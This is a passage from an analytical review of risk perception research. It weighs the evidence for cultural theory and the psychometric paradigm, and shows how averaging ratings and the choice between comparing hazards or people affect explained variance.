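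In *A Quantitative Test of the Cultural Theory of Risk Perceptions*, Marris, Langford and O'Riordan (1998) could assign only 32% of respondents to one of the four types. They required a score above the sample average on one bias and on no other. Most of the remaining respondents were above average on several. This counts against the version of the theory in which people keep one outlook throughout life. Michael Thompson, another cultural theorist, holds that people change outlook as they move between settings such as work and home, and a single doorstep interview cannot test that.

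The researchers also interviewed 70 people from organisations chosen to represent particular outlooks. In a radical environmental network, 85% of members counted as egalitarians under a looser rule, but only 22% of Scout leaders counted as hierarchists, and people starting businesses showed no distinctive outlook. The environmentalists and the Scout leaders differed on nine of the 13 hazards. But the network campaigned against nuclear power and road building, so its members' concern about nuclear power and cars is not independent evidence that their general outlook produced it.

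### The French test

A much larger survey found even weaker links. Brenot, Bonnefous and Marris (1998), in *Testing the Cultural Theory of Risk in France*, used interviews with a representative sample of 1,022 people about 20 hazards and measured each bias with five translated statements. The biases explained at most 6.3% of the variance in the danger people saw to themselves and their relatives. The highest correlation was 0.20, between hierarchism and concern about terrorism.

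Again, the results partly matched the predictions. Egalitarians worried more about industrial hazards, and hierarchists about crime and terrorism, but individualism predicted almost nothing. The sample was so large that a correlation just above 0.10 was significant at the 0.001 level, although a correlation of that size explains only about 1% of the variance.

The French statements did not measure the biases very consistently, which weakens correlations, but correcting for this still leaves the theory with little predictive power. The hierarchist scale had a reliability of 0.60, where 1 is perfect. The standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the reliability, which raises 0.20 to about 0.26, or an R² of 7%.

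### Whether the comparison is fair

Marris and colleagues argue that comparing R² values favours the psychometric questions. Asking whether people dread nuclear power, or expect it to kill, is almost the same as asking how risky they think it is. The cultural questions mention neither risk nor technology, so any link between the answers and perceived risk depends on many intermediate beliefs. In the 1998 paper, they call the cultural biases "much more distant variables".

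The argument is sound, but it lowers the value of the psychometric result. If dread is nearly a synonym for riskiness, a correlation between them explains little about why people disagree. Sjöberg similarly says that dread is probably a consequence of perceived risk and not its cause.

Age, sex, class, education and income offer a fairer comparison for cultural theory than dread does, because they are just as remote from the riskiness question as the cultural biases are. In Norwich, these background variables explained 6% of the variance in riskiness on average, against 3% for the biases. In France, they explained up to 7.8%, against 6.3%. Remoteness from the question could explain why the biases predicted riskiness less well than dread did, but not why they did no better than the background variables. For 16 of the 20 French hazards, the biases did add some predictive power to the background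 variables, so they were not just a substitute for those variables.

Sjöberg's own alternative explained well over 60% of the variance in the perceived risk of nuclear waste, using people's attitude to the technology, their general sensitivity to risk and their view of a specific risk. The last two predictors are themselves about risk, and attitude may follow from perceived risk as easily as dread does. Sjöberg treats attitude as a cause, but a survey that measures both at once can't show which causes the other.

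Cultural outlook may be more useful for explaining what people want done about a hazard than how risky they rate it. In Norwich, hierarchist scores correlated at 0.46 with the view that environmental concern restricts industry too much, which was higher than any correlation between a cultural bias and a risk rating. Brenot and colleagues also conclude that the scales predict policy preferences better than risk ratings.

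### The dispute over the results

Sjöberg (2002), in *Are Received Risk Perception Models Alive and Well?*, criticised two recent papers for drawing optimistic conclusions from low explained variance. He also objected to a very small convenience sample and a very low response rate. The papers were most likely those Marris and her co-authors published from the Norwich survey in 1997 and 1998. One dealt with risk characteristics and the other with cultural biases, which matches Sjöberg's description, and Willis and colleagues note that his comment includes a graph of the 1997 findings.

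The sample was too poor to show how common any opinion was in Norwich, let alone in Britain. But poor data do not explain the disagreement, since the Norwich average of 24% is close to Sjöberg's own 22%. Sjöberg judges a theory by how much variance it explains, while Marris and colleagues also value a pattern of weak correlations that the theory predicted in advance. Cultural theory has some support by that second standard, but the correlations are too small for someone's outlook to predict much about how risky that person will consider a given hazard.

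Sjöberg's research designs have drawn criticism too. In 1999 he reported that perceived risk depends mostly on how probable a harm is, while demands to reduce risk depend mostly on how severe it is. Slovic replied in *Are trivial risks the greatest risks of all?* (1999) that the questions had produced this result, because asking about the risk of particular outcomes, some of them trivial, led people to take "risk" to mean probability. Sjöberg answered with two new studies that asked about both the riskiness of activities and the risk of unwanted events, and again found that severity mattered more for demands to reduce risk.

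Slovic's reply addresses a different claim from the one about explained variance, but the problem he raises may affect both. People asked about the risk of a nuclear accident may estimate how likely it is, while people asked about the risk of nuclear power may also consider how many people an accident would kill. Severity and dread would then predict the second answer better than the first, and a low R² for ratings of accident risk would partly reflect the wording of the question.

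## Separating the effect of averaging from the question asked

When Sjöberg and other critics stopped averaging the ratings, they also switched from comparing hazards to comparing people. Either change could lower R². Willis, Fischhoff and colleagues called this a confound, meaning that two possible causes occur together and nobody can tell which one produced the result.

Separating the effect of averaging from that of the question asked requires two less common kinds of analysis. One compares hazards without averaging. *Taxonomic Analysis of Perceived Risk* (Kraus and Slovic, 1988) did this by analysing each person's ratings separately. The other compares people using averages, as Barnett and Breakwell (2001) did by taking each person's mean rating over many hazards. The table gives the R² for perceived risk from one study of each kind.

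| | Comparing hazards | Comparing people |
|---|---|---|
| **Averaged** | Mean ratings of each hazard: Slovic and colleagues in 1985, about 50–61% for laypeople | Mean ratings by each person: Barnett and Breakwell, 10% and 30% |
| **Not averaged** | One person at a time: Kraus and Slovic, median 69% | One hazard at a time: Sjöberg, mean 22% |

Gardner and Gould thought their low R² most likely came from using individual ratings, and Sjöberg wrote that the high figures were "really mostly a function of aggregation". Both compared the top left of the table with the bottom right, which differ in the question asked as well as in averaging. Slovic and colleagues also changed both in their 1986 reanalysis.

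Willis and colleagues argue that the purpose of a study should decide whether it compares hazards or people. An agency setting priorities among hazards needs to know how the hazards differ, while one writing safety messages for different audiences needs to know how people differ. Averaging is more of a practical matter. In their first study, the researchers wanted ratings of 83 environmental hazards on 43 scales, which would have taken 3,569 answers per person. They gave each of their 125 participants only eight of the scales, so they had to use averages to assemble the full set.

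### What averaging does by itself

Suppose each hazard has a level of threat that everyone perceives, and this level affects dread and riskiness ratings equally. This shared signal has a variance of 1 across hazards. Each person's ratings also contain noise with a variance of 4, which includes sincere differences of opinion as well as careless answers. The noise in the dread ratings is unrelated to the noise in the riskiness ratings.

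One person's ratings on either scale then have a variance of 1 + 4 = 5. The two scales share only the signal, so their correlation is 1/5, or 0.20. Averaging over *n* people leaves the signal unchanged but divides the noise variance by *n*, so the correlation between the means is 1/(1 + 4/*n*).

| People averaged | Correlation | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 4% |
| 10 | 0.71 | 51% |
| 30 | 0.88 | 78% |
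| 100 | 0.96 | 92% |

Averaging raises R² from 4% to 92% without changing anyone's opinions, so researchers can get a better fit simply by recruiting more people. The higher figure is accurate for the hazards' average ratings but greatly overstates the fit to any one person's answers.

Across people, however, the correlation between dread and riskiness in this example is zero. Everyone perceives the same signal from a given hazard, so their ratings of it differ only in noise, and the noise in one scale is unrelated to the noise in the other. For the same reason, the correlation stays at zero when each person's ratings are averaged over many hazards.

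Barnett and Breakwell's results are similar but less extreme. They averaged each person's ratings over eight voluntary hazards and, separately, over eight involuntary ones. They predicted people's concern from dread, knowledge, gender and three measures of experience. Adjusted R² was 10% for the voluntary hazards and 30% for the involuntary ones. Dread was the best predictor both times. Averaging therefore doesn't guarantee a high R². But eight hazards are few to average over, and a longer list might have produced a better fit.

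### Comparing hazards one person at a time

Kraus and Slovic gave 96 people descriptions of 32 unnamed hazards, each defined by seven characteristics. They told participants only which technology the hazards belonged to, such as pesticides, railways or nuclear reactors. Willis and colleagues report that the seven characteristics explained a median of 94% of the variance in mean riskiness, with a range of 92–96% across technologies. When Kraus and Slovic analysed each person separately, the characteristics explained a median of 69%, with a range of 27–98%.

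Some of this fit is due to chance, because seven predictors unrelated to riskiness would still explain about 23% of the variance across 32 hazards on average. The usual adjustment for this lowers the median for individuals from 69% to about 60%, and the median for means from 94% to about 92%. The design also made a good fit more likely, because participants had little to go on except the descriptions and did not have to judge the characteristics themselves. In an ordinary survey, people may rate nuclear power partly on things the questionnaire never mentions. The study is therefore better evidence that people can use these characteristics fairly consistently than that they normally do. Kraus and Slovic found that the importance of each characteristic varied between people and between hazards, but not enough to invalidate the earlier results from group means.

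Two ordinary surveys also show the effect of averaging when the comparison is still between hazards. In Norwich, the average size of the correlations between the nine characteristics and riskiness was 0.53 for mean ratings and 0.28 within individuals. For a typical characteristic, R² fell from about 28% to about 8%. The correlations among the characteristics fell from 0.51 to 0.28, although their pattern stayed similar. In Chile, correlations among ten characteristics fell from 0.32 to 0.15. The two factors summarise the correlations among characteristics, so the map fits the averages much better than it fits most people's own ratings.

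### Four analyses of the same ratings

Willis and colleagues' second study was the first to apply all four analyses to one set of ratings. They recruited 30 people through two school-parent organisations and a church group in Pennsylvania. Each person rated 34 environmental hazards, such as acid rain, ski resorts and nuclear power plants, on 17 characteristics. They also rated each hazard's overall risk, its risk to the environment alone and its acceptability. The mean ratings produced three factors: ecological impacts, aesthetic impacts and scientific understanding.

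The table shows the percentage of variance (R²) that three factors explained in each analysis. Where the researchers ran a separate analysis for each person or hazard, the figure is the mean.

| Analysis | Overall risk | Ecological risk | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing hazards, averaged over people | 81.3 | 93.3 | 69.1 |
| Comparing hazards, one person at a time | 62.1 | 66.7 | 53.2 |
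| Comparing people, averaged over hazards | 65.9 | 52.1 | 58.9 |
| Comparing people, one hazard at a time | 47.9 | 48.5 | 33.1 |

For overall risk, R² falls by 33 points from the top row to the bottom. Giving up averages accounts for 19 of those points if that change comes first and 18 if it comes second. The switch to comparing people accounts for the rest, so each change causes about half of the fall.

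The split is less clear for the other two ratings. For ecological risk, giving up averages causes a drop of 27 points when comparing hazards but only 4 when comparing people. For acceptability, the drops are 16 and 26 points. Willis and colleagues describe the effects of averaging and of changing the question as comparable, which is true of overall risk but oversimplifies the results for the other two.

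Willis's 47.9% for people judging the same hazard is about twice Sjöberg's average of 22%, but part of the gap arises because only Sjöberg's figure is adjusted. With three predictors and about 26 people per hazard, the same adjustment would lower Willis's figure to about 41%. Willis and colleagues suggest that the characteristics they used may have been unusually good at separating people with different beliefs, or that their well-educated participants, 70% of whom had a college degree, may have answered unusually consistently.

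People's habits in using scales may also have raised the figure. Someone who tends to pick high numbers will rate both damage and risk high, which creates a correlation between people even if their beliefs are the same. Slovic and colleagues rescaled each person's answers in 1986 to limit this, while Willis and colleagues report no such step. But a liking for high numbers can't be the whole explanation, because people who gave high ratings for ecological damage tended to give low ratings on the aesthetic scales, where a low number means that a hazard spoils its surroundings. A general tendency to see harm everywhere would fit both the high ratings and the low ones.

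The choice of respondents can also affect the correlations. Gardner and colleagues sought a wide range of opinion about nuclear power, and their 367 respondents included environmental campaigners, carwash attendants and nuclear engineers. Riskiness correlated 0.44 with dread and 0.63 with catastrophic potential, compared with 0.24 and 0.32 for nuclear power in the Oregon data. The procedures differed, but a group with more varied opinions has more disagreement for the characteristics to explain. A single R² therefore can't describe how well the characteristics explain disagreement in general.

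### Applying the shared map to each person

A separate factor analysis for each person gives each person their own factors. One person's main factor might combine damage to wildlife with ugliness, while another's might combine it with scientific uncertainty. The 62.1% and 66.7% for individuals therefore don't show how well the shared map fits them.

Willis and colleagues tested the shared map with what they call a hybrid analysis. They used each hazard's scores on the three factors from the averaged data to predict each person's ratings of ecological risk. The mean R² was 45.8%, compared with 66.7% for each person's own factors and 93.3% for the averaged ratings. Most people's ratings were related to the shared factors in the same direction but to different degrees. Higher ecological impact significantly predicted higher risk ratings for 22 of the 30 people. Aesthetic impact was a significant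 predictor in the expected direction for nine people, and scientific understanding for six.

The gap between 45.8% and 66.7% suggests that personal differences are more than random error. If they were only error, as in the invented example, the group's average ratings of the characteristics would predict a person's riskiness ratings better than that person's own ratings would. In that example, with 100 people, R² is 19% using the group's mean dread ratings and 4% using the person's own. In Willis's data, the person's own ratings predict better. People who rate a hazard as more damaging than the group does also tend to rate it as riskier. They may be reasoning from damage to risk, or they may have an overall impression of the hazard that affects both answers.

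The study had only 30 participants, 12 of whom answered every question. In three extreme cases, missing answers removed up to 13 of the 34 hazards from a person's factor analysis, leaving very little data for 17 scales. The researchers also fixed the number of factors at three for everyone, although some people's ratings pointed to a different number.

The study has little to do with dread, because the questionnaire had no dread rating and left out deaths and illness. Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007), in *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*, addressed this gap by running the same kinds of analysis on ratings from Santiago, with more traditional hazards and characteristics. They again found that R² fell when they used individual ratings instead of averages and when they compared people instead of hazards, and that the two effects were similar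 in size. The agreement matters because the Chilean questionnaire was much closer to the surveys Sjöberg was criticising. However, DeKay and Willis co-wrote both papers, so this is not an independent replication.

*Participant-focused analysis* (2008) covers only comparisons between people. After averaging each person's ratings over hazards, the researchers found two interpretable factors, one for catastrophic potential and one for social and personal exposure. They concluded that the classic model may explain differences between people as well as between hazards. Social and demographic background was related to people's positions on the two factors but explained little by itself. A person's position on these factors describes how they see hazards in general, so it can't explain why they fear nuclear power but not pesticides.

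### How much of Sjöberg's objection survives

Sjöberg was right that averaging inflates the fit. In the hybrid analysis, the shared factors explained about half as much of the variance in a typical person's ratings as in the mean ratings.

He was wrong to attribute the difference mostly to averaging. Averaging accounted for only a little over half of the difference for overall risk in Pennsylvania, and the Chilean results agree. His figure of about 20% concerns disagreement about a single hazard and does not apply to everything an individual says about risk. In Pennsylvania, each person's own ratings of the characteristics explained an average of 62% of the variance in how that person rated the risk of different hazards.

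His finding about disagreement is harder to dismiss, because it does not depend on any comparison with averaged data and the Norwich survey produced a similar figure. The higher figure from Pennsylvania comes from 30 people and a questionnaire that did not ask about dread. For most hazards, the standard characteristics probably explain well under half of the disagreement between people.

### Keeping people, hazards and scales together

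All four analyses discard some information. Averaging removes differences within the group, and separate analyses produce factors that researchers can't easily compare. Three-way component analysis instead uses every person's ratings of every hazard on every scale. *Three-way component analysis* explains that the method summarises the people, the hazards and the scales with a few components each, then describes how these components are related.

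The relations form a small table called the core array. For each combination of components, the model multiplies the person's, hazard's and scale's weights by the matching core value. It then adds up these products to predict a rating. Suppose there is one hazard component for nuclear technologies, one scale component for dread, and two components for people, with core values of +2 and −1. If the hazard and scale weights are both 1, a person with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on the two people components has a predicted dread rating of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−1), or 1.4 points above the overall average. Someone with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 has a predicted rating 0.4 points below it. The mean of the two ratings is 0.5 points above the overall average, which is 0.9 points away from each person's predicted rating.

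Van Mechelen and Kiers, in *Individual Differences in Anxiety Responses to Stressful Situations*, used this kind of model to study how people's anxiety responses vary from one situation to another. Siegrist, Keller and Kiers (2005), in *A New Look at the Psychometric Paradigm of Perception of Hazards*, applied it to a Swiss mail survey in which people rated 26 hazards on nine characteristics. Differences in how people saw the hazards correlated with outside measures, including general trust. Careless answers alone should not produce a correlation with trust. Siegrist and colleagues concluded that researchers should more often use methods that allow for individual differences.

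A later Swiss mail survey of 448 people compared averaged and three-way analyses of food hazards. The averaged ratings again produced dread and unknown factors. The three-way analysis used two components, which the researchers labelled "unobservable hazards" and "familiar hazards", to describe how people differed. These differences were related to how much people preferred natural foods. The usual map can therefore reappear in averaged ratings even when people with different attitudes see the hazards differently. But three-way analysis mainly describes the ratings, and doesn't by itself show how much the characteristics contribute to judgements of riskiness.

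Multilevel modelling also avoids the choice between averages and individuals, because it estimates differences between hazards and differences between people at the same time. In the invented example, it would find a correlation between dread and riskiness of 1 at the level of hazards and 0 at the level of individuals, without averaging the ratings first. Langford, Marris and colleagues (1999) used this method to reanalyse the Norwich ratings in *Simultaneous Analysis of Individual and Aggregate Responses in Psychometric Data*. But they did not examine how the characteristics related to riskiness, so their reanalysis can't be used to work out how much of the fall in R² came from averaging.
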